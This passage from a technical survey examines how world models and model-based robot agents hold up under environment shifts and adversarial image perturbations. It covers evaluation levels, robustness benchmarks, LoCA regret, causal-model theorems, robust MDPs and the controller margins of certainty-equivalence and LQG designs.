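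These results all come from simulated worlds that did not change. After a dynamics shift, such as new friction or a moved weight, error on old recordings also fails to measure how well the model predicts the new dynamics.

### A ladder of evidence

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts current tests into eight levels. The higher levels give more direct evidence that a model helps an agent decide.

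| Level | Question, for a model of the box |
|---|---|
| L0 | Does the predicted video look real? |
| L1 | Does it match what happened in a recording the model has not seen? |
| L2 | Does it show the right task and the right objects? |
| L3 | Does it obey everyday physics, so that the gripper never passes through the box? |
| L4 | Do different pushes lead to the right differences in where the box ends up? |
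| L5 | Does the model correctly predict success or return? |
| L6 | Does it rank a given set of policies in the right order? |
| L7 | Does an agent that uses the model make better decisions in the real world? |

Level 4 is the first level that tests a world model rather than just video quality. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can take a command as input and still produce a smooth, realistic video that doesn't depend on it. A model that always shows the box sliding neatly to the marker could do well up to level 3, but it wouldn't help a planner choose which push to make. Conversely, a latent model that doesn't produce images may do badly at level 0 and well at level 7.

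Yu and colleagues looked at what roughly forty papers on world models for robot policies had measured. The most common were level 1 and level 7, often only those two. Final success depends on the planner, the reward and the data as well as on the model, so this pair of results does not show what the model contributed. Only about a dozen papers tested whether the model ranks policies correctly. Almost none reported what Yu and colleagues call the *exploitability gap*,

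XGap = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)

where π̂ is the policy that looks best in the model, Ĵ its predicted return and J its real one. For Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball-dodging agent, the gap between simulated and real survival was 1,893 steps. The adversarial rate from the previous section measures the same kind of failure for single plans. The forty papers are a sample that Yu and colleagues read from their own tables, not a full audit, but a missing measure is hard to overlook forty times.

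The ladder has no separate level for robustness. A model can pass level 7 on the old table and fail level 4 on the waxed one, so a robustness test has to repeat the relevant levels in each changed world. Yu and colleagues ask researchers to state which shifts they tested, and warn against a single overall score in which attractive video can make up for bad decisions. If a leaderboard must have a single score, they suggest setting it to zero whenever the model fails at level 4, 5 or 6.

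WorldModelGym, the benchmark from Reka, tests decisions directly. In its current form, each question gives the world model a short history and five action sequences, four that look alike and one random. The benchmark picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and the score is

normalised regret = (best return − return of the chosen sequence) / (best return − return of the random sequence)

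In one question, a robot arm has to press a button. The five sequences actually earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33 points, the last being the random one. A model that leads to choosing the first sequence scores 0, one that leads to the second scores 348/587, or 0.59, and one that leads to the random sequence scores 1. Picking one of the five blindly would score 0.58 on average, so on this question a model needs a score well below that to show any understanding.

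An earlier version of the benchmark, with 125 tasks, measured a kind of retention. Reka first ran a trained policy normally in the real environment, then ran it there again while showing it only the world model's predictions of what was happening. The score was the second return divided by the first. The policy was fully trained before the world model was used, so it could not learn to avoid situations where the model is wrong. Agents that train inside a world model can learn to do this, which makes the model look better than it is.

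Both versions keep the environment the same, so they measure how far an agent can rely on a model in familiar conditions. The newer version also fixes each sequence in advance, so it leaves out replanning.

### Tests that change the world

An agent tested in the same building it explored can do well from memory. Sinha's *MapShift* separates memory from the ability to revise a model. The agent first explores an environment without reward. The benchmark then changes distances, the connections between places, the dynamics or the meaning of things before giving the agent tasks that require planning, inference or adaptation.

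In a diagnostic comparison, updating beliefs after the environment changed gave an advantage of 0.304 on the benchmark's scale when connections had changed and 0.724 when meanings had changed. The usual test, in the unchanged environment, measured this advantage as 0.102, understating it by factors of about three and seven. Some rankings of planning performance also reversed when the test protocol changed. Because the diagnostic is deterministic, these figures are good evidence that the two kinds of test measure different things, but they do not show how well current learned agents cope with such changes.

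Robust-Gymnasium, the benchmark from Gu and colleagues, covers more kinds of disturbance. It has over 60 tasks, from walking robots to a robot hand that turns a pen, and lets researchers combine disturbances to sensors, actions and the environment. It also distinguishes agents trained with a disturbance from agents that first encounter it during testing. In a running task with random noise on the sensors or the actions, the returns of standard model-free agents fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most when the agents had not trained with the noise.

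Methods designed for robustness had trouble too. One of them, OMPO, did much worse when gravity and wind varied, or when a hopping robot's torso and foot varied in length. The type of disturbance also mattered. A four-legged robot's performance fell more when a language model chose its false sensor readings than when random noise from the same range was used.

PCRPO, a method for tasks with safety limits, performed better with noise in training and testing than without any noise, which goes against a simple trade-off between robustness and performance. Gu and colleagues suggest that the right amount of disturbance during training may improve performance overall. If so, some agents are still below the trade-off curve and can become more robust without losing performance.

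### Attacks on different parts of an agent

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn from simulated experience and act without planning, on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. An attacker with full knowledge of the agent's networks makes small changes to the camera images, targeting one of five parts of the agent. The task and its physics stay the same.

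The next table gives scores for two of the agents, R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE. Each score is the agent's performance as a share of the highest possible, averaged over a range of attack strengths that starts at zero. Without an attack, R2-Dreamer scored 0.98 on Meta-World and 0.93 on the DeepMind tasks, and Dreamer-InfoNCE scored 1.00 and 0.90.

| Target of the image changes | R2, Meta-World | InfoNCE, Meta-World | R2, DeepMind | InfoNCE, DeepMind |
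|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Which action the policy prefers | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| How certain the policy is | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| The critic's estimate of future reward | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| The internal state | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Agreement between predicted and observed states | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The agents withstand random noise fairly well but fail badly under deliberate changes within the same limits, so a test with random noise is little evidence of safety from an attacker. Good performance without disturbances doesn't guarantee robustness either. A third agent, Dreamer-Pro, succeeded in 97 percent of Meta-World runs without an attack, almost the same as R2-Dreamer, but scored only 0.63 with random noise.

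Attacking the critic did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and attacking the policy's certainty did the most in 28. The two targets specific to a world model, the internal state and the agreement between predictions and observations, were the most damaging in only 8. Attacks on them still did a lot of damage, but many model-free agents also have a critic and a policy. The benchmark includes no model-free agents, so it can't show that the world model makes these agents more fragile.

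On four of the DeepMind tasks, Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing. These are R2-Dreamer's average scores, including the runs with random noise:

| Images affected | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.58 |
| First half of the episode | 0.75 |
| Second half | 0.81 |
| Every second image | 0.77 |
| Every fourth | 0.94 |
| Every sixth | 0.96 |

Changing early images does more harm than changing the same number of late ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's memory, which retains a false belief after the attack has stopped. That fits the quick improvement when most images are clean, because each clean image helps to correct the belief. But the harm also lasts for physical reasons, since a robot that has fallen over in the first half has to get up in the second, however accurate its beliefs are by then.

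Simple defences, such as compressing or smoothing the images, recovered part of the loss, but much of that recovery disappeared when the attacker took the defence into account. Keeping the agent secret may not help much either, because on one task, image changes made for one agent also considerably harmed the performance of the other three. Anyone claiming robustness against attackers should therefore assume that the attacker knows about the defence.

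### What a robustness claim should state

- **The departures:** what changed, by how much, how often, and whether the agent met anything similar in training.
- **The scores:** nominal performance and performance in each changed world, since a ratio or an average can hide either.
- **The measure:** average, worst case or another, with the probabilities or the set of worlds behind it.
- **The reference point:** how well an agent that knew the new world could have done.
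- **The agent's opportunities:** whether it could replan, collect new data or retrain after the change, and how long that took.
- **The comparison:** which other agents took the same test, and whether they had the same data and computing.
- **The gap between prediction and reality:** for an agent that simulates, the predicted and the real return of the plans it chose, at the amount of search it normally uses.
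- **The uncertainty:** the number of runs and training seeds, and whether the researchers tuned the agent on the same departures they tested.

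## Are agents that simulate more brittle than agents that do not?

When an agent plans with a wrong model, its failures are easy to explain, because anyone can compare what the model predicted with what happened. It is tempting to conclude that simulation makes agents brittle. But agents without a world model also fail when the world changes, so a fair test has to expose both kinds to the same change. Few studies do this, and in those that do, neither kind is consistently more brittle. After the same weight shift, the box-pushing planner of Suliga and colleagues and the diffusion policy they compared it with both fell to 0 percent success. In *LeMémoire*, imitation did better than a latent world model on some of the shifted tasks. (Both studies come up again in the section on correcting a model.)

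### Robot policies that predict video

*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests two kinds of robot policy under the same seven changes. *Vision-language-action models* (VLAs) start from a network trained on images and text, and map camera images and an instruction directly to actions. *World action models* (WAMs) start from a network trained to generate video. They predict the coming images along with the actions, or predict the images first and then infer which actions would produce them. Most WAMs don't compare the outcomes of several candidate actions, as a planner does. The study therefore tests whether predicting the future makes a policy more robust, but leaves open whether planning does.

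The table gives success rates in percent on two simulated benchmarks, one with a two-armed robot and one with a single arm.

| Change | LingBot-VA (WAM), two arms | π0.5 (VLA), two arms | X-VLA (VLA), two arms | Cosmos-Policy (WAM), one arm | π0.5 (VLA), one arm | X-VLA (VLA), one arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 78.4 | 65.6 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 98.1 |
| Camera position | 28.9 | 45.6 | 23.2 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 23.4 |
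| Robot's starting pose | 36.2 | 27.6 | 65.2 | 63.3 | 77.5 | 89.7 |
| Wording of the instruction | 87.3 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 75.7 |
| Lighting | 89.0 | 49.6 | 63.1 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| Background | 91.3 | 71.7 | 58.6 | 88.9 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Image noise | 80.9 | 64.9 | 49.7 | 92.7 | 89.7 | 62.7 |
| Extra objects | 87.9 | 56.8 | 34.8 | 82.2 | 85.7 | 71.8 |
| All changes | 74.2 | 58.6 | 53.1 | 82.2 | 85.7 | 71.4 |

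A WAM has the best overall score with two robot arms, and a VLA has the best with one. The WAMs do well under new lighting, image noise and extra objects. They do worse when the camera or the robot starts in a different position, and X-VLA clearly beats them when the robot's starting pose changes.

Part of LingBot-VA's lead is not due to robustness, because its success rate was already higher before the test conditions changed. It keeps 81 percent of its original success rate, as does X-VLA, the weakest of the three on that benchmark. On one-arm tasks, π0.5 keeps 88 percent and Cosmos-Policy keeps 83 percent.

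The models also learned from very different data. π0.5's training data included 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, more from other types of robot, and web images with captions and questions. LingBot-VA trained on 16,000 hours of robot recordings. Cosmos-Policy was fine-tuned directly from a pretrained video generator on 185 demonstrations, very little robot data for its score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pretraining reduces the need for varied robot data, and that enough varied robot data can replace video pretraining. This is plausible, but no two models in the study differ only in whether they predict the future. A cleaner test would train the same network on the same recordings, with and without predicting future images.

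Differences in implementation can change scores just as much. An older VLA, π0, scored 53.6 overall in previously published results but 69.4 when the researchers reran it. Its score with a moved camera rose from 13.8 to 61.0.

None of the seven changes affects the physics, so the results don't show how either kind of policy copes with a slippery table, for example. Predicting images also takes time. π0.5 needs 63 milliseconds to produce its next 50 actions, while the fastest WAM needs 300 milliseconds for 36 actions. LingBot-VA, with the settings for the two-armed benchmark, needs 5.2 seconds for 32 actions.

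### A reward that changes in one place

A world model should be a clear advantage when only the reward changes, as in the earlier example of the moved marker. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei et al., 2020) introduced a test of this called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. Neuroscientists use similar experiments to find out whether people and animals plan ahead or act out of habit.

In the box example, the test has three phases. In the first, the table has two markers, worth 4 and 2, and the robot learns to push the box to the one worth 4 from almost anywhere. In the second, that marker's reward drops to 1, and every attempt starts right beside it, in an area the box cannot leave. The robot therefore learns about the new reward but gets no experience of the rest of the table. In the third, the box starts from the middle of the table. A good planner pushes it to the other marker at once,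 while a model-free agent first has to correct its estimates for the rest of the table.

The *LoCA regret* counts the training steps the agent needs in the last phase, each weighted by the share of test runs that still fail. In a small grid world, a planner that recalculated the value of every state had a regret of zero. Two model-free methods, Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning, had regrets of 14,920 and 39,520 steps.

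The researchers then tested MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays board games and Atari games by searching with a learned model. They used a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. MuZero's regret was 2,240 steps at best, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which has no model. MuZero therefore adapted faster than Sarsa(λ), but more slowly than a planner should. PlaNet could not learn the original task at all, probably because the task takes 80 to 120 steps.

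*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test and applied it to PlaNet and DreamerV2, the 2020 version of Dreamer. The agents had to steer a jointed arm to one of two targets using camera images. Both learned the original task, but neither adapted when the reward changed.

The fault was in how the agents trained their models. Both agents store past experience in a *replay buffer* and keep training on random samples from it. Most of these samples showed the old reward, so DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward after it changed. When the researchers emptied the buffer as the reward changed, the model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train only on new data, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

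A planner can even do worse than a model-free agent after such a change. In a grid world, Wan and colleagues compared three simple model-based agents that had learned the original task about equally well. Only one adapted, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. The model-free agent, Sarsa(λ), kept going to the old target and collected its reduced reward of 1.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, substantially improved adaptation in both PlaNet and DreamerV2 by changing the replay buffer. They removed old samples only from the neighbourhood of new ones, so the outdated rewards disappear but the samples from the rest of the environment stay. The method depends on a measure of which states are close together, learned early on from random behaviour that may not reach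 every part of a large environment.

These results are dated, since the agents are from 2018 to 2020. Researchers have developed other ways of choosing what to replay, and *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several. Curious Replay, for example, favours experience that can still improve the model. But nobody seems to have published a LoCA test of DreamerV3 or a newer agent, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still relies on the 2022 results. It also points out that the test is narrow. The experiments change one reward and leave the dynamics alone, so an agent could pass and still fail when the dynamics change, as they would on a waxed table.

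### Models that keep only what matters for reward

MuZero trains its model to predict the reward, the expected return and the action that the search will rank highest, but not the next image. Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if it gives the right returns for a certain set of policies, whatever else it gets wrong. Such a model can ignore the colour of an object if no reward depends on it.

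Agents can learn more efficiently when their models leave out some of the detail in what they observe. *VIGOR* (2026) compares Dreamer, whose features must contain enough information to reconstruct the image, with TD-MPC2, which has no image decoder and focuses on values and planning. TD-MPC2 learned faster across a range of tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite.

A value-equivalent model can fail on new actions because it may merge situations that had the same return under the old ones. Suppose the robot has only ever pushed gently, and needs three gentle pushes to get the box to the marker, whether the box starts in the middle of the table or near the edge. Both situations have the same return, so the model may represent them as one. But a hard push from the middle would put the box on the marker and earn 1, while a hard push near the edge would knock it off the table and earn 0. A model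 that has merged the two situations must predict the same return for both, so it is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. A model that predicted the position of the box would at least distinguish them.

Van Seijen and colleagues measured a related effect with models that predict several steps at once. These models receive only the first action, so they predict what will happen if the agent then acts as it usually does. Fast-JEPA avoids this problem because it receives the whole action sequence. The table gives the regret in training steps, first for learning the second task from scratch and then for adapting to it after the local change.

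| Steps predicted at once | Learning from scratch | Adapting to the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

The five-step model learns the task about 20 percent faster than the one-step model, but its regret after the change is about 20 times as high. It has learned where the agent's old behavior leads, which is useful only while the agent keeps behaving that way.

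This may be part of MuZero's problem too, but the evidence is indirect. Wan and colleagues suspect that the problem arises at least partly because MuZero updates its value estimates only for states it visits. More complete training targets might also help. For example, the offline version of MuZero in *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) trains the predicted features to match the encoding of the next observation.

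### The same planner with different features

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna et al., 2026) found large differences in brittleness among agents that used the same cross-entropy planner with three different latent world models, which suggests that simulation itself does not cause brittleness. LeWorldModel describes the whole scene with one list of numbers and learns its encoder from the task data. DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder that describes the image patch by patch. SlotContrast-WM is *object-centric*, meaning that it starts from frozen features similar to DINO-WM's and groups them into *slots*, ideally one for each object.

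On the block-pushing task Push-T, SlotContrast-WM succeeded 84.7 percent of the time under normal conditions, compared with 74.7 percent for a model whose slots split objects up and mixed them with the background. As the slot encoder trained, planning success rose with how well the slots separated the objects (a correlation of 0.96) and levelled off once the separation was good.

The next tests changed colours, sizes and shapes that had been constant in training. When objects had new colours, SlotContrast-WM did best and DINO-WM got only moderately worse, but LeWorldModel's performance collapsed. On Cube, the task with a robot arm and a cube, a new background colour or a camera turned by five degrees lowered LeWorldModel's success rate to about 48 percent, which is the rate that random actions achieve in this version of the task. The other two models stayed close to their normal performance.

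Frozen features from large-scale pretraining seem to be the main reason for the difference, and an imitation policy could use the same features. But even with these features, all three models failed when an object in Push-T had a new shape, because the shape affects how the object moves when the agent pushes it.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

An agent can also fail when every object looks familiar and the physics is unchanged. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on standard tasks and then gave them new goals. The new goals require positions and actions that all occur in the training data, but rarely together.

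In Push-T, for example, the recorded experts almost always move towards the block when they are far from it, so a world model can predict the next image quite well without using the action. If a planner later simulates moving the agent away from the block, the model may still predict that it moves closer. Avoid-T requires moving away because its new goal is to keep the agent clear of the block. Nam and colleagues fed the models different actions in the same situation and found that the predictions changed least where the experts' behaviour had been most uniform. Predictions that change little with the action aren't necessarily wrong, but they give the planner less basis for choosing between actions.

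Here are the success rates in percent. The original tasks are Push-T, Insert-Peg and Cube, and each is followed by variants with new goals.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Predictor given true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 100.0 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Insert-Peg | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
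| Extract-Peg | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 16.7 |
| Cube | 30.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| Cube-Hop | 7.3 | 75.3 | 88.7 | 95.3 |

LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model have almost the same architecture and the same score on Push-T, but the Sensorimotor World Model scores 58 points higher on Avoid-T. It is also trained to infer each action from the features before and after it, much like the small network in the round-trip check, which forces the features to record what actions do. However, it takes one past image as input instead of three, which may also account for some of the gap.

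The predictor in the last column receives the objects' true positions instead of images, and it solves Avoid-T every time. LeWorldModel's features must therefore contribute a lot to its failure there. But even with true positions, the predictor drops from 92.7 to 70.7 percent on Stack-T and from 74.0 to 16.7 percent on Extract-Peg, both of which involve contact between objects. Its predictions of what happens on contact evidently do not generalize well to new combinations.

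DINO-WM performs fairly well with new colours but falls from 74.0 to 11.3 percent on Avoid-T, so robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. The planners also had few chances to correct errors, because they executed all 25 actions of a plan before replanning and could make at most two plans.

Every agent in AnyGoal has a world model. A policy that only imitates the Push-T experts would probably do badly on Avoid-T because it would head for the block. A policy that accepts a goal image might do better, and testing one on the same tasks would be useful.

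### Must a general agent contain a model?

Some theorists argue that agents can't be robust without a world model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate *causal model*, one that describes which things influence which.

Suppose a robot sorts closed boxes into heavy and light ones by colour, because the factory paints heavy boxes red. If someone paints all the boxes red, their weights stay the same, and the robot should stop relying on colour. If a new supplier sends heavier boxes, the factory will paint more of them red, and colour is still a good guide. A robot that responds correctly to every such change must have learned that weight determines colour and not the reverse. An outsider could reconstruct the causal model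 by observing which mixtures of changes make the robot's decisions switch. If those decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the relevant part of the environment, so it applies to sorting boxes but not to pushing them. It also assumes that the agent's policy for each change is available, as if the agent had been told what changed, although in practice noticing the change is often the hard part.

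Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the argument to agents that act on their environment. Their agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, such as pushing the box to the marker, then to a corner and then back, as well as goals that offer a choice between such sequences. Its failure rate f is defined relative to the best possible agent, so with f = 0.1 it succeeds at least 90 percent as often. From the policy alone, an outsider can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

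√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−f)) )

The method is to offer the agent choices. For example, the robot could choose between two goals: turning the box with at most k of its next 100 pushes, or with more than k. A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If a push turns the box 10 percent of the time, the robot's choice switches when k is around 10, so the value of k at the switch reveals the probability.

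For P = 0.9, a perfect agent and goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.06. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the bound rises to 0.085. Even a fairly unreliable agent therefore needs an accurate model to pursue long goals. By contrast, it is provably impossible to recover a useful model from the behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if the agent is optimal.

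The proof assumes that the world is finite, that the agent observes it completely, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption of complete observation and extends the result to less general agents.

A more basic objection is that an agent can "contain" a model in the theorem's sense without ever simulating anything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many different things. The theorem shows that the policy holds the same information as a model, but not that the agent has a separate part that predicts the next state, or that it ever runs a rollout. The theorem would apply to a VLA that could pursue enough goals just as well as to a planner, so it is no argument for simulating before acting.

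Richens and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities never change. Their agent is general because it can pursue many goals in one world, but it might still fail if that world changed, for example if someone waxed the table.

Finally, the guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose a push knocks the box off the table once in 1,000 times. For a perfect agent with goals of 51 steps, the bound allows an error of about 0.006, six times the true probability. An agent can therefore be very capable by the theorem's standard and still have learned almost nothing about how likely a serious accident is.

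## What does planning for the worst case cost?

An agent can prepare for a change in the world by planning with a whole set of models instead of one. The designers of the box-pushing robot may not know how much wax is on the table, but they may be confident that the friction lies between two values. The robot can then judge each policy by how well it does at the least favourable friction in this range, and choose the policy with the best result. In symbols, the planner solves

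max_π min_{w ∈ U} J(π, w)

where J(π, w) is the expected return of policy π in world w, and U is the *uncertainty set*, the worlds that the designers want to guard against. The worst-case return, which served above as a test score, is now what the planner maximises. Researchers call this problem a *robust Markov decision process*. (An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor.) The standard theory goes back to two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

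### A fast route and a slow one

Suppose the robot can take the box to the marker by two routes. The fast route runs along the edge of the table, and pays 10 if the box arrives and −20 if it falls off. The slow route stays in the middle and always pays 7. If the fast route succeeds with probability p, its average value is

10p − 20(1−p) = 30p − 20

| Chance of success on the fast route | Fast route | Slow route |
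|---|---|---|
| 95% (the model's prediction) | 8.5 | 7 |
| 90% | 7 | 7 |
| 85% | 5.5 | 7 |

A planner that trusts the model takes the fast route and expects 8.5. If the uncertainty set includes every chance of success from 85 to 95 percent, the fast route's worst case is 5.5, so a robust planner takes the slow one. The robust planner averages 1.5 less per trip than the trusting planner if the model is right, and 1.5 more if the true chance is 85 percent.

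The robust planner's choice depends on how low the set extends. Each percentage point added at the lower end reduces the fast route's worst case by 0.3, and the two routes tie when the set reaches down to 90 percent. If the set stops above that, the robust planner makes the same choice as the ordinary one, so its caution has no effect. For example, if the set stops at 92 percent and the true chance is 80 percent, the robot still takes the fast route and earns 4 on average instead of 7. If the set extends below 90 percent, the robot gives up the full 1.5 whenever the model is right.

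The max-min rule also ignores how likely each world is. Suppose the chance of success is 95 percent on 99 days out of 100 and 85 percent on the remaining day. The robust planner still takes the slow route every day, which lowers its average reward by 1.47 per trip. The slow route would raise the average only if more than half of the days were bad. A robust plan therefore makes most sense when nobody can estimate these probabilities, or when a bad day does more harm than the rewards reflect.

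### A separate worst case in every state

To find a robust policy, a planner can adapt the usual method of working out the value of an action from the values of the states it may lead to. It replaces the predicted probabilities with the least favourable ones in the set:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min_{P ∈ U(s,a)} Σ P(s′) max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

U(s,a) contains the allowed next-state probabilities after action a in state s. A computer repeats the calculation until the values settle. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that each repetition multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, just as in ordinary planning. For the sets they study, finding the least favourable probabilities requires only a search over a single number, so robustness need not require much more computing.

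The formula uses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This is correct only if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that any allowed error in one state can occur together with any allowed error in another. Designers usually choose rectangular sets because the planning problem can otherwise become intractable.

But rectangular sets can include worlds that cannot exist. Suppose the fast route now crosses two patches of the table. On a rough table, the box always crosses the first patch and crosses the second 92 percent of the time. On a slippery table, it crosses the first 92 percent of the time and always crosses the second. The whole table is either rough or slippery, so the fast route succeeds 92 percent of the time either way and is worth 7.6, more than the slow route. A rectangular set also allows the first patch to be slippery while the second is rough. The chance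 of success is then 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85 percent, and the fast route is worth only 5.4. The robust planner therefore takes the slow route, although the fast one is better on every table that could exist.

### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

Control engineers can calculate some of these losses exactly in the linear-quadratic problem described earlier. The worst outcome in that problem is *instability*, in which the controller's corrections make deviations grow. Suppose every push moves the box 2.5 times as far as the model predicts. A robot that tries to correct a 1 cm deviation moves the box 2.5 cm, which leaves it 1.5 cm off on the other side. The next correction leaves the box 2.25 cm off.

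The *gain margin* is how far the true strength of the actions can depart from the modelled strength before the system becomes unstable. By 1977, engineers knew that an optimal linear-quadratic controller that observes the full state is guaranteed to stay stable even if its actions are only half as strong as its model assumes. Most real controllers have only noisy measurements, so they add a filter that estimates the state using its own copy of the model. This combination is called the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that LQG controllers have no guaranteed gain margin.

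Doyle's proof is a small example with two state variables, one action and one measurement. Its two adjustable numbers are the weight on deviations relative to the effort of correcting them and the strength of the random disturbances. If both are 1, the system becomes unstable when the actions are about 6 percent stronger than modelled. If both are 10,000, it becomes unstable when the actions are about 0.01 percent stronger or 1 percent weaker than modelled. The controller is optimal for its model in both cases. Engineers had often changed these two numbers to try to make a controller less sensitive to errors.

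The result means that optimality for the model is no evidence of robustness. Not every LQG controller is fragile, but engineers have to test the margin of each design. As a remedy, Doyle suggested designing the filter as if there were additional noise, even though it would then no longer be optimal for the model.

### Trusting the estimate or allowing for its error

In Doyle's example, engineers know the model and ask what happens if it is slightly wrong. A learned model is known to be slightly wrong, so an agent that plans with one has to decide whether to account for the error.

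Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, take it into account in three steps:

1. Fit the matrices A and B, which describe how the state and the action affect the next state, to a number of trials.
2. Estimate how far each fitted matrix could be from the true one. One way is the *bootstrap*, which simulates many new data sets from the fitted model, fits a model to each and measures how much the results vary.
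3. Choose a controller that performs well on the fitted model and stays stable for every pair of matrices within these error limits.

Let ε_A and ε_B be the largest possible errors in the two matrices, k the strength with which the best controller reacts to a deviation, and h the most that the well-controlled system can amplify a disturbance. The cost of the robust controller then exceeds the lowest possible cost by a fraction of at most

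5 (ε_A + ε_B k) h

provided that (ε_A + ε_B k) h is no more than 1/5. In a system with one state variable whose deviations shrink by 20 percent per step, h is 5. With k = 1 and errors of 0.01 in both matrices, the cost is at most 50 percent above the minimum. If deviations shrink by only 5 percent per step, h is 20 and the same errors are too large for any guarantee.

The simpler approach, *certainty equivalence*, computes the best controller for the fitted model as if the model were true. In Dean and colleagues' simulations, this often produced an unstable system, even with plenty of data. But Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that it has the better guarantee once the model is accurate enough. If both of the model's matrices are within ε of the true ones, the excess cost of certainty equivalence is at most proportional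 to ε², while the bound for the robust controller is proportional to ε.

The square arises because the cost hardly changes near its minimum. A small error ε in the model causes an error in the controller of at most a constant times ε. The excess cost is proportional to the square of the controller's error, so halving the model's error cuts the bound on the excess cost to a quarter. The model's error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of trials N.

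| | Certainty equivalence | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on excess cost for model error ε | proportional to ε² | proportional to ε |
| Bound on excess cost after N trials | proportional to 1/N | proportional to 1/√N |
| Fall in the bound with 100 times as many trials | 100 times | 10 times |

Suppose, using invented constants, that the bounds are 40ε² for certainty equivalence and 2ε for the robust controller. They are equal at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.01, certainty equivalence has the smaller bound (0.004, compared with 0.02), but at ε = 0.1 the robust controller does (0.2, compared with 0.4).

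The guarantee for certainty equivalence also requires a much smaller estimation error. Mania and colleagues' bound grows with the fifteenth power of a number that measures the size of the system's matrices, while the bound for the robust controller grows with its square. Doubling this number multiplies the first bound by 32,768 and the second by 4. The exponent of 15 is larger than necessary because Mania and colleagues preferred a short formula to a tight one. Still, no single error limit can work for every system, because if the true effect of an action is as small as the estimation error, the fitted model may show no effect, and there may be no stabilising controller to compute.

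Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that a robust controller must perform worse when the model is good, but Dean and colleagues' experiments did show that pattern. The experiments also suggest a compromise, which is to guarantee only stability. Of their two robust designs, the one that did this, without also limiting the loss in performance, did better when the model was accurate. Mania and colleagues explain that when the errors are small, the stability requirement no longer rules out the certainty-equivalent controller, so the design produces that controller. When the errors are larger, the requirement still protects the system.

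A robot that keeps learning while it works can keep its total excess cost over T steps to roughly √T by treating its latest estimate as correct and adding some random exploration. An earlier robust method had a guarantee of about T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, these bounds are 1,000 and 10,000.

### Does robustness need more data?

A robust policy has to work in many worlds. Shi and colleagues found that whether learning one takes more data depends on how the designers measure the distance between the model's probabilities and the alternatives. They assume the agent can draw sample outcomes for any action in any state of the nominal world, and ask how many samples it needs to come within a given margin of the best possible worst-case return.

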